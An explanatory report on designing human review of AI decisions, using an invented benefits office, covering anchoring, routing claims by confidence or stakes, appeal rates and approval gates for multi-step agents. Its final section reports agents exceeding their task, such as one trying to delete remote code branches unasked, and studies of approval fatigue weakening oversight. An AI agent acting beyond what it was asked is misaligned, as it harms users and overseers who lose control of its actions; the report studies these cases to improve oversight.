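Doctors may stick to their first impressions even when they aren't required to write them down. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 doctors solved cases with or without GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers proposed that some doctors had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but they didn't test this, and poor prompting could also explain the result.

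The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial were more willing to revise than the radiologists. After they consulted the AI, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps improved in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The design of the screen may explain the difference. It showed the doctors where they and the AI agreed and disagreed, gave arguments for and against each diagnosis, and then required them to keep or revise their answer. The radiologists saw only a flag and a percentage. The two experiments also differed in profession, task and type of AI, so this explanation needs a direct test.

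That trial also exposed a problem specific to language models. The judge-first doctors pasted their own answers into the system with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of judge-first cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. Some of the apparent agreement therefore came from the AI repeating the doctor's answers. An office can avoid this by running the AI before the caseworker opens the claim, storing its answer and revealing it only after she commits to her own. Any explanation that compares the two answers can come afterwards.

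### Time, irritation and token answers

Requiring reviewers to judge before they see the AI's answer may add less time than it seems. The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both orders. In the doctors' trial, the AI-first group averaged 631 seconds per case and the judge-first group 688, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding the six doctors who did not follow the instructions raised the judge-first average to 723 seconds and made the difference statistically significant.

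Those gaps amount to 9% and 15% of the AI-first time. If AI-first review in the invented office takes six minutes per claim, or 1,000 hours a month, a similar increase would add about 90 to 150 hours a month, the upper figure being almost the hours of a full-time caseworker. The office would have to time its own staff, because the percentages come from medical cases rather than benefit claims.

Reviewers may dislike the extra step even when it adds no time. The radiologists who judged first found the AI useful for 17% of images and rated its effect on their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 36% and 4.2 in the other group. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse on the questions where the AI was wrong. Complaints are therefore poor evidence that the step is failing, but staff who resent it have a reason to get around it.

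The easiest way to get around a judge-first rule is to enter a token answer. A caseworker could enter "pay" on every claim and start thinking only when the AI disagrees, which would in effect be AI-first review. These experiments were too short to show whether reviewers start doing this over months of routine work. All six doctors who broke the instructions in Everett and colleagues' trial were in the judge-first group, and some pasted in the case without their own answers. This is weak evidence of evasion, though, because only that group had to paste in answers.

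The form can make token answers hard to recognise. Fogliato and colleagues preset every likelihood to 0% and every diagnosis to "no", and about three-quarters of the likelihoods stayed at 0%. Most findings really were absent, but the researchers couldn't tell a deliberate 0% from an untouched preset. The invented office should leave the first answer blank and ask for something that requires opening the file, such as the monthly income on the latest payslip. It should also hide the yellow marks on doubtful claims until the caseworker has answered, because they reveal part of the AI's view. A caseworker who enters the same first answer on nearly every claim and then adopts the AI's whenever it differs is probably not judging the claims before seeing the AI's answer.

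### What a first answer is worth

Suppose that caseworkers in the invented office get 10% of claims wrong when they work alone, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The office's original check was an AI-first review, and its figures show both effects of anchoring. Caseworkers let through 40% of the AI's errors, instead of the 10% they would miss working alone, but when the AI is right they get only 2% of claims wrong, instead of 10%.

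If the caseworkers answer first, they disagree with the AI on 1,400 of the 10,000 claims. The AI is wrong on 450 of these and the caseworker on 950. Both are wrong on another 50 claims, and these errors go unnoticed because the two answers agree. If the caseworkers then settle a share *r* of the disagreements correctly, the month ends with 50 + 1,400(1 − *r*) wrong claims. To do better than the 390 errors of AI-first review, they must settle about 76% correctly. If they always sided with the AI, they would settle 68% correctly and leave the same 500 errors as the AI alone.

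| How the invented office decides | Wrong claims a month |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 1,000 |
| The AI alone | 500 |
| The caseworker sees the AI's answer first | 390 |
| The caseworker answers first and changes 5% of the answers that differ from the AI's | 975 |
| The caseworker answers first and settles 80% of disagreements correctly | 330 |
| Caseworker and AI answer separately, and a second caseworker settles disagreements | 190 |

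The first answers are useful mainly for identifying the 1,400 claims that deserve another look. If caseworkers treat the AI's answer as an interruption, as many of the radiologists seem to have done, the office pays for the first judgement and gets almost no benefit from the AI.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the procedure in the last row. A human and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer is final, and if they disagree, a second human decides between them. If each human has accuracy *h*, the AI has accuracy *a* and all errors are independent, the final answer is correct with probability *ha* + *h*[*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)]. The first term covers claims that the first human and the AI both get right, and the second covers disagreements that the second human settles correctly. With *h* at 90% and *a* at 95%, the result is 98.1%.

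The office would need 11,400 human judgements for this. A majority vote among three caseworkers, with the third voting only when the first two disagreed, would need about 21,800 and leave 280 wrong claims. Berger and colleagues found the same advantage when they reanalysed six datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. Their procedure was up to ten percentage points more accurate than a human majority vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. They combined answers that people and machines had already given, so they did not test whether staff would keep judging carefully under such a system.

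The calculation also depends heavily on the caseworker and the AI making errors independently. If the caseworker makes the same mistake on half of the AI's 500 errors, perhaps because both rely on the same misread payslips, 250 errors count as agreements and never reach the second caseworker.

### Choosing an order

Showing the AI's answer first makes sense when the AI is clearly more accurate than reviewers working alone and mistakes, such as sending a letter to the wrong department, are easy to reverse. Reviewers still need time to open the documents, or they will add little to the AI's answer.

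Judging first suits decisions where following a wrong AI answer would do serious harm, and where reviewers are about as accurate as the AI or have information it lacks, for example from speaking to the claimant. It also requires a screen that explains disagreements and enough time to resolve them. Without these, the office may do better to keep showing reviewers the AI's answer first.

Having the reviewer and the AI answer separately suits yes-or-no decisions that are hard to undo, such as stopping someone's housing support, provided that people and the AI tend to make different mistakes and the office can afford someone to settle disagreements. Having the AI present evidence without a recommendation is most promising where finding and comparing documents takes most of the time but the decision depends on judgement, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment.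 The caseworker must be able to open the original documents.

An office that doesn't know how accurate its caseworkers are without the AI can have them judge a random 1,000 of the month's claims before seeing the AI's answers. That sample would contain about 50 of the AI's errors. If the caseworkers need as much extra time per case as the doctors did, judging first would add 9 to 15 hours of work.

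## Choosing which cases reach a person

Reviewing all 10,000 claims at six minutes each would take the invented office 1,000 hours a month. Suppose it can pay for only 200 hours, enough for 2,000 reviews. It then needs a routing rule to decide which claims go to a caseworker and which the AI settles alone. The rule affects how many errors the caseworkers can correct and what kinds the office finds out about.

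### Five routing rules

| Rule | Claims that reach a caseworker | Errors that never reach one |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | All claims in the queue | Wrong rejections before the queue |
| Review what the AI is unsure of | Claims where the AI's confidence is below a set level | Confident mistakes |
| Review by stakes | Claims where a mistake would do serious or irreversible harm | Mistakes in claims that look minor |
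| Review a random sample | A fixed share, drawn by lot | Most individual errors, because they fall outside the sample |
| Review on appeal | Claims whose claimants object | Wrong payments, and wrong refusals that claimants accept |

Having caseworkers review every claim avoids routing mistakes, but they may still be unable to recognise an error in the AI's answer. If the claimant uploaded the wrong payslip, for example, nothing in the file contradicts that answer.

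Routing by uncertainty relies on a confidence score, which is the AI's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. The office might send a caseworker every claim that scores below 90%. This works best if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that the AI is right on 90% of the claims it scores at 90%, and so on. But even a perfectly calibrated AI is wrong on about ten of every 1,000 claims it scores at 99%, and none of those ten reaches a caseworker.

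Many confident mistakes begin before the AI applies any rules. If the software reads a monthly income of €950 as €9,500, the claim looks like an easy refusal because €9,500 is far above any plausible income limit. The confidence score reflects how clearly the rules apply to the figure, not whether the figure is right.

Routing by stakes sends a serious refusal to a caseworker however confident the AI is, so it can catch confident mistakes. But it misses small errors that add up. If an AI wrongly refuses 200 heating supplements of €40 each, claimants lose €8,000 a month, although no single claim looks important enough to review. Routing by stakes also fails if the system misjudges the stakes, for example by overlooking an eviction notice among the claimant's documents.

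A random sample can contain any kind of error, including high-confidence mistakes and wrong payments. But a 20% sample leaves out about four errors in five and can miss a rare problem altogether.

### What 2,000 reviews can achieve

If the caseworkers review a random 2,000 claims, they see about 100 of the month's 500 errors. With a detection rate of 60%, they catch 60 of them. They also wrongly override 2% of the 1,900 correct outputs, which adds 38 errors. That leaves 478 errors, only 22 fewer than if the AI had worked alone.

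Now suppose that the AI's confidence scores are informative enough to put 350 of the errors into the 2,000 reviewed claims.

| Claims reviewed | Errors among them | Caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong claims at the end | Errors never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 | 0 |
| A random 2,000 | 100 | 60 | 38 | 478 | 400 |
| The 2,000 least certain | 350 | 210 | 33 | 323 | 150 |

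Routing leaves fewer errors than full review here, 323 instead of 390, with a fifth of the work. The 8,000 claims that caseworkers skip under routing contain only 150 errors. If the caseworkers reviewed those claims too, they would correct 90 errors and create 157, and that net increase of 67 is the whole difference between the two totals.

The same reasoning shows which claims are worth reviewing. For a single claim, the probability *p* that the AI's answer is wrong replaces the overall error rate in the earlier formula. A review reduces the expected number of errors when *p* is above *w*/(*d* + *w*), where *d* is the detection rate and *w* is the rate of wrong overrides. In the invented office, this threshold is about 3.2%. If the office cares only about the number of errors, it should not review any claim on which the AI is more than 96.8% likely to be right, even if reviews cost nothing.

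If *k* of the 2,000 claims the router sends for review contain errors, the month ends with 540 − 0.62*k* wrong claims. Routing therefore does better than full review only if at least 242 of the 500 errors are among the reviewed claims. The office can't check this from the reviewed claims alone, because the caseworkers would find the same 210 errors whether the other 8,000 claims contained 150 errors or 1,500.

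Counting errors treats all wrong decisions as equally harmful, which is rarely reasonable. Suppose wrongly refusing housing support does twenty times as much harm as wrongly paying it. A caseworker reviewing a refusal prevents the larger harm by catching an error and causes the smaller one by overriding a correct refusal. Review then reduces expected harm whenever the chance of an AI error is above about 0.17% (one in 600), so caseworkers should review almost every such refusal. If the highest-stakes claims are no more error-prone than others, giving them all 2,000 review places would still leave 478 wrong decisions, but the 60 corrected errors would be among the most harmful.

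EU law may already require something like this. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the office can't let the AI refuse claims alone just because its confidence is high, unless one of the article's exceptions applies.

### When errors become rare

These calculations assume that the detection rate stays at 60% whichever claims the caseworkers see. That is doubtful, because people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people looked for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

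Professionals also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a breast screening service's normal work, spread over nine months so that cancers stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

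People who rarely find anything seem to stop searching sooner and require stronger evidence before reporting a target. A caseworker who has confirmed 200 correct outputs in a row might likewise spend less time on the next payslip and explain away an odd figure. These were visual searches, so the percentages may not apply to reading documents.

When caseworkers review every claim, one in 20 contains an AI error. Among the routed claims, about one in six does, so caseworkers might catch more than 60% of the errors in them. An improved AI that made 200 errors a month would make full review harder, because only one claim in 50 would contain an error. The earlier calculations for that AI may therefore overestimate the share of errors caseworkers would catch.

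Routing can also make the reviewer's task harder. The AI tends to be unsure about blurred documents and unusual households, and caseworkers may struggle with the same claims. People who expect more errors may also report more that don't exist, which would raise the rate of wrong overrides. In the invented office, with the other figures unchanged, routing leaves fewer wrong claims than full review's 390 as long as the detection rate stays above 41%. If detection stays at 60%, the rate of wrong overrides can rise to about 6% before routing does no better than full review.

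Reviewers' behaviour can also change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but only 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all. Over the whole period, the radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative findings. These rates don't show who was right, but an office that measures its caseworkers only in the first month shouldn't rely on the result for years.

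### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold is based only on the AI's chance of being wrong. It sends a doubtful claim to a caseworker even if she is likely to do worse than the AI. In *learning to defer*, a model also estimates how well the human would do on the case. The simplest version gives a case to the human when the human's estimated chance of being right is higher than the AI's.

One early system combined a classifier, which makes the decision, with a "rejector", which determines whether to pass the case to a human expert instead. The trade publication Health Imaging reported that the developers had so far tested it only with simulated experts. Real experts are harder to model because they get tired, learn and differ from one another.

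Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of being wrong on each of two kinds of claim. The first kind includes a handwritten payslip, and caseworkers catch 90% of the AI's errors and spoil 2% of its correct answers. Reviewing 100 of these claims would correct 18 errors and create about two. The second kind depends on whether the claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. If caseworkers catch 30% of the errors and spoil 10% of the correct answers, reviewing 100 of these claims would correct six errors and create eight. A confidence threshold treats both kinds the same, while a good deferral model sends only the claims with handwritten payslips to a caseworker.

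To learn this difference, the model needs past cases with both a human answer and a reliable correct answer. An office that has routed by confidence for a year has human answers only for claims where the AI had low confidence, so it doesn't know how well caseworkers would have done on the rest. The model may also need retraining when experienced staff leave.

Learning to defer does not solve the problem of confident mistakes either. If the deferral model receives the same misread €9,500 as the AI, it will also treat the claim as an easy refusal. It can catch the mistake only if it receives other information, such as the image quality of the payslip, or if its training data include enough similar mistakes.

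### Giving the case to the AI, the doctor or both

A router can also control whether the human sees the AI's answer. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with 227 professional radiologists who assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patients' clinical histories, or with both. The average assessment of five experienced chest specialists served as the correct answer.

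Some radiologists assessed different patients in each condition. Others assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so they would forget the AI's predictions. In a third version, radiologists assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. This let the researchers compare a radiologist's judgement of the same patient with and without help.

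The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They moved their answers towards the AI's, which made them more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy. The radiologists therefore had useful information to add but combined it badly with the AI's prediction.

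Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two errors when combining the AI's prediction with their own judgement. They gave the prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated it as independent evidence although it came from the same X-ray they had just examined. A radiologist who suspects a faint shadow and then learns that the AI has flagged it counts the same shadow twice. Underweighting alone would only reduce the AI's benefit, but double counting can make its help harmful.

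The researchers then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction, the harm from wrong decisions and the cost of the radiologist's time. Most cases went either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction, and few went to a radiologist assisted by the AI. Many more would have gone to assisted radiologists if the radiologists had combined the information correctly, so better training could change the result.

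This was a calculation from experimental data, and no hospital ran the policy. The AI was an academic model from 2019 that used only the image, and the main analysis covered two broad groups of findings rather than a complete diagnosis. A newer system that could also read the clinical history would take away some of the radiologists' advantage. Still, one of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, called for a clear separation between the roles of AI and radiologists in a 2025 *Radiology* editorial with the physician Eric Topol (announced in RSNA, 2025).

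In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested routing policies on people. Online participants judged whether statements were true or false, and some saw the probability that each statement was true, as estimated by the language model GPT-4o. The researchers measured how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence, used those measurements to predict the results of five policies, and then ran all five. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual result.

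When the AI was confident, people who saw its estimate were less accurate than the AI alone. They trusted their own knowledge too much, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide these cases and gave people the uncertain ones together with its estimate. Hiding the estimate made no detectable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing the right cases. But when people had to decide every case, showing them the estimate clearly helped. A simple three-level signal, such as "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true", worked about as well as an exact probability.

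The two experiments had different results on whether an uncertain AI's estimate harms the person who sees it. The participants and tasks were very different, so an office would have to test this on its own claims. Both experiments support letting the AI decide alone when it is confident and accurate. An office that does this accepts some confident mistakes because people would make more mistakes on those cases.

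That argument depends on the AI's confidence being calibrated, which the fact-checking analysis assumes. It also favours human review less as AI improves. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, the best policy would still send people a substantial, though much smaller, share of statements, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

### Sending part of a case

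A caseworker without time to review a whole claim may have time to answer one question about it. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which an AI assesses every part of a case and a person assesses only a few parts. They tried it on peer review for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and divided the reviewer's task into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims.

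In their setup, the AI's scores on all ten aspects are always available, but the budget allows only a few human scores. A statistical model uses both to predict the final outcome, here the average score from the paper's reviewers. The routing rule chooses the aspects for human scoring that minimize the prediction's expected squared error.

If the relationship is linear and every paper gets the same set of aspects, the value of asking a person about one aspect is *β*² × Var(*u*), where *u* is the part of the human score that the AI's scores don't predict, Var(*u*) is how much that part varies between papers, and *β* is how strongly it affects the outcome. A human answer is valuable only if both terms are large enough. If the AI always rates clarity one point higher than people do, the gap is predictable, so *u* barely varies and a human score adds almost nothing. If the AI gives nearly every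 paper the same score for evidence while people's scores vary widely, asking a person is worthwhile, as long as evidence matters to the outcome.

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers from 2019 and 2021 with three inexpensive language models. The AI was a poor reviewer by itself. Of 2,246 papers the conference had rejected, GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 2,166. When the researchers used its ten aspect scores to predict the reviewers' average on a ten-point scale, the typical error was about 0.70 points. The error fell to 0.481 with human scores on all ten aspects, and to 0.475 with the AI's scores and only three human ones.

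Other plausible rules for choosing aspects worked much worse. With a budget of two aspects, picking those where the AI and people were likely to disagree most gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the best rule. Disagreement is a poor guide because some of it is predictable and some does not affect the outcome. Picking by importance alone was often worse than picking at random.

The rule was also simpler than the theory might suggest. With a budget of three, it selected evidence, originality and significance for every paper. Versions that adapted to the AI's scores on each paper did slightly worse. At least on these data, the office's equivalent would be a fixed checklist of questions for caseworkers rather than a system that picks different questions for each claim.

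A language model extracted the human scores in this test from old reviews, rather than people answering questions about individual aspects. The same reviews supplied the outcome that the system had to predict. In a stricter test, the researchers took the human scores from one reviewer and predicted the average score of the others. Three aspects recovered 89% to 95% of the improvement available from all ten, compared with 94% to 98% in the easier test. Both tests still measure agreement with past reviewers, who may have been wrong or biased. The results also don't show how much time the system would save, since a reviewer has to read the paper before answering even one question.

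Ethics was never among the chosen aspects. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed it, so its human score hardly varied and the formula gave it almost no value. A benefits office would have the same problem with rare but serious facts, such as signs that a claimant is fleeing domestic violence. Tan and colleagues recommend that the organisation choose such aspects in advance and always have a person assess them. In their data, this added one question per paper and barely changed accuracy.

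### What appeals reveal

If staff review only the cases that claimants appeal, they spend no time on review until somebody objects, and the person who objects often knows facts that are missing from the file. But this leaves claimants to decide which cases get reviewed, and many people with a good case never appeal.

Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, require advance approval for many treatments and sometimes use AI to review the requests. They wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), though the published figures don't separate AI-assisted decisions from others. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of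 those they reconsidered.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the share overturned was 67% in 2025. This figure covers only non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers, so the drop from the earlier 80.7% may not be a real improvement. The insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

The overturn rate of about 80% in the 2024 figures covers only denials that people appealed, and these are not a random sample. People who appeal are more likely to have a strong case, a persistent doctor or the energy to fill in forms. They appealed 11.5% of denials, so appeals overturned about 9% of all denials. Nobody reconsidered the other 88.5%. Even if every overturned denial was a mistake, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%, depending on the cases that nobody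 appealed.

Insurers may also overturn a denial that was correct when they made it, for example because the doctor supplied a missing document on appeal. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any denial that the insurer upholds on appeal, which may encourage insurers to overturn more denials themselves. In two US insurance markets without this automatic review, insurers overturned 47% and 43% of appealed denials in 2025.

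A random sample of denials gives a much better estimate of how many are wrong than appealed denials do. The inspector general of the US health department drew 250 denials from one week in June 2019 and had experts examine the files. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports that an estimated 13% of denials at 15 of the largest insurers met Medicare's coverage rules, so they probably should have been approved. Insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials in 2019.

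Only 7.5% of denials led to an appeal in 2019. If the estimate that 13% of denials were wrongful held for the whole year, appeals could have corrected 58% of the wrongful denials only if every appeal had concerned a wrongful denial and succeeded.

Overturn rates can also vary greatly within one system. In June 2024, insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials for admission to skilled nursing facilities, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). For long-term hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation, the figures were 36% and 43% (ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*). Patients had appealed only 18% of the nursing facility denials, and the inspector general was concerned about the rest. A 95% overturn rate is a good reason to investigate the original decisions, but it can't replace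 a sample of the denials nobody appealed.

Suppose that half of the invented office's 500 errors are wrongful refusals and that 11.5% of those claimants appeal. Even if every appeal succeeds, the office corrects about 29 errors. If it then trains its router on successful appeals, the router will learn to pick out claims that resemble those of people who appeal, and may send caseworkers even fewer claims from people who don't.

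### Combining the rules

The office can split its 2,000 reviews among several rules. It could reserve some for serious refusals and use most of the rest for the claims on which the AI is least certain. A small random sample of the remaining claims would show what the router misses. Tan and colleagues recommend random full reviews for this reason, since an AI can repeat the same mistake across many cases that no person sees.

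Suppose the office gives 1,800 reviews to uncertain claims and 200 to a random sample of the rest. If errors are evenly spread among the original 2,000 uncertain claims, about 342 wrong claims would remain each month instead of 323. The increase would be smaller if the office dropped the 200 least doubtful ones. The random sample would contain four or five errors a month, of which caseworkers would catch two or three. After a year, the office would have about 32 examples of errors in claims the router had not selected, and could check whether many of them involved misread payslips.

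The random claims should arrive in the ordinary queue without a label. The sample is meant to find mistakes the AI made with confidence, and a caseworker who knows the AI was confident about a claim has a reason to look at it less closely.

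## Placing the check when an AI agent acts over many steps

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to act by itself, such as by opening files, changing records and sending messages. It may take hundreds of actions to finish one task, so a designer has to decide at which points a person should check its work.

Suppose the benefits office receives 300 forms from claimants who have moved. It asks an agent to find each claimant's record, enter the new address and send the claimant a confirmation email that repeats the address. Besides reading the forms and records, the agent must change 300 records and send 300 emails.

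Errors build up when an agent acts over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes a three-step job correctly 97% of the time and a 50-step job only about 60% of the time. In practice, one mistake often causes others. If two claimants are both named Maria Costa and the agent opens the wrong record, it can carry out the next two steps perfectly and still replace one woman's address with the other's, then email her the other woman's address. The office can't take back that email, even if it restores the record.

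A caseworker can supervise this task in four ways. The first three use an approval gate, a point where the system stops until a person approves the next step.

| Position | What the caseworker does | Approvals needed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | Reads the proposed steps before the agent starts | 1 | The agent carries out a good plan badly |
| Approve each action | Agrees to every record change and every email | 600 | The caseworker stops reading the requests |
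| Approve only irreversible or out-of-scope actions | Lets the agent change records but holds the emails | 300, or one batch | An action that looks safe does harm |
| Watch, interrupt and review afterwards | Follows a log, can stop the agent, then checks the finished records | 0 | Emails leave before the caseworker reacts |

### Approving the plan

Reading a plan takes little time, and one correction can prevent many errors. If the agent proposes to match forms to records by name, the caseworker can tell it to also use the date of birth, which prevents the Maria Costa mistake before the agent touches a record.

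People seem to examine plans more critically than individual actions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take one action, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't measure how many errors users catch, since someone may reject a sound plan because they want something else.

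*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested user involvement in planning and in execution separately. In the study, 248 online participants used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both and some could do neither.

Editing helped when the plan was flawed. In a currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent skipped one of them. Nobody who had to accept this plan got a correct result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. But editing also damaged good plans. In an alarm-setting task where the original plan was correct, success among people who did not supervise the execution fell from 95% without editing to 75% with it.

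Supervising the agent's actions helped with a different kind of error. For a trip to Japan, the plan was sound but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary. When the agent ran unsupervised, 3% to 6% of participants got a correct result, compared with 22% to 23% when they could correct its actions. Across all six tasks, the four groups had success rates of 47% to 56%, which did not differ significantly.

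Plausible plans also misled people. Among participants who could not edit the currency plan, 80% to 89% trusted it to produce the right outcome, which it never did. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than current ones, so its success rates are out of date. The experiment is still a reason not to rely on plan approval alone. The caseworker may approve a plan to match records by name and date of birth and never learn that the agent misread a date.

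### Approving every action

If the caseworker spends 20 seconds on each of the 600 requests, she needs three hours and 20 minutes. If she takes two minutes to compare each one with the claimant's form, she needs 20 hours, and the office might as well have her enter the addresses herself.

Long runs of permission requests lead to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests, and the company's later announcement reports 97%. A high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are probably harmless.

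To test attention directly, Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses an AI model to judge each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

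Anthropic published this comparison to justify making the automated check the default in its product. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Low stakes explain the decline during a session less convincingly, since the stakes stayed the same. The automated check did somewhat worse in an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, letting 17% through. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

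Even an attentive reviewer may not learn enough from the request to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files, and a few reports fell into both groups. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that requests to approve single commands, the most common kind in current products, give users the least information. A caseworker asked to approve "Change address in record 48213" would learn just as little without seeing the form beside the record.

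### When oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can follow, and that person also has their own work to do. As they approve one request after another, they pay less attention. Over months, they also practise the underlying task less and lose the skills they need to recognise a wrong action.

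The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training on those approvals could produce more such summaries and make the next reviewer's task harder.

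Anthropic's experiment supports the paper's claim about attention, since testers caught fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated. The evidence for the claim about lost skills is weaker, coming mostly from research into other automation and chatbots and from developers' accounts of their own work. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and the paper reports no new experiment to test it.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a multi-step plan is already under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but reviewers need attention and skill to use them, and an explanation can be wrong.

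They recommend that an agent show all its changes together after completing a logical unit of work, and stop for explicit verification before a consequential step, rather than ask for more approvals. They also recommend breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI, because a better screen can't prevent fatigue or keep skills fresh.

### Stopping only at certain actions

Most designs for selective gates route actions, rather than claims, by their stakes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The gate classifies actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do.

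*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for scientific computing. By default, the agents can read logs and edit files within the user's project without asking. They need confirmation to write elsewhere in the user's home directory or to submit a workflow (a set of computing jobs).

Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions can greatly reduce the number of requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million agent actions and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and almost half of them came from software engineering, where developers can often restore an earlier version.

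The invented office would have a much larger share, because half of its 600 changes and messages are emails. It could let the agent change the records but hold all 300 emails in an outbox. The caseworker would then review one list showing each form beside the matching record, with conflicting dates of birth at the top.

A gate for out-of-scope actions is harder to define. If the agent merged the two Maria Costas' records as duplicates, it might be using a permission it needs for other work, though nobody asked for the merge. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on the code). The agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only local copies. When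 Anthropic's automated check let such actions through, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

### Watching with the power to interrupt

The caseworker could instead let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. If the agent sends one email per second, all 300 go out within five minutes. A caseworker who needs two minutes to notice a problem stops the agent after 120 emails have gone out. Interrupting would be much more useful if each email were held for an hour before sending.

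Users of Claude Code move towards this position as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, in about 9% of turns, up from 5%. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent. It argues that a rule requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety.

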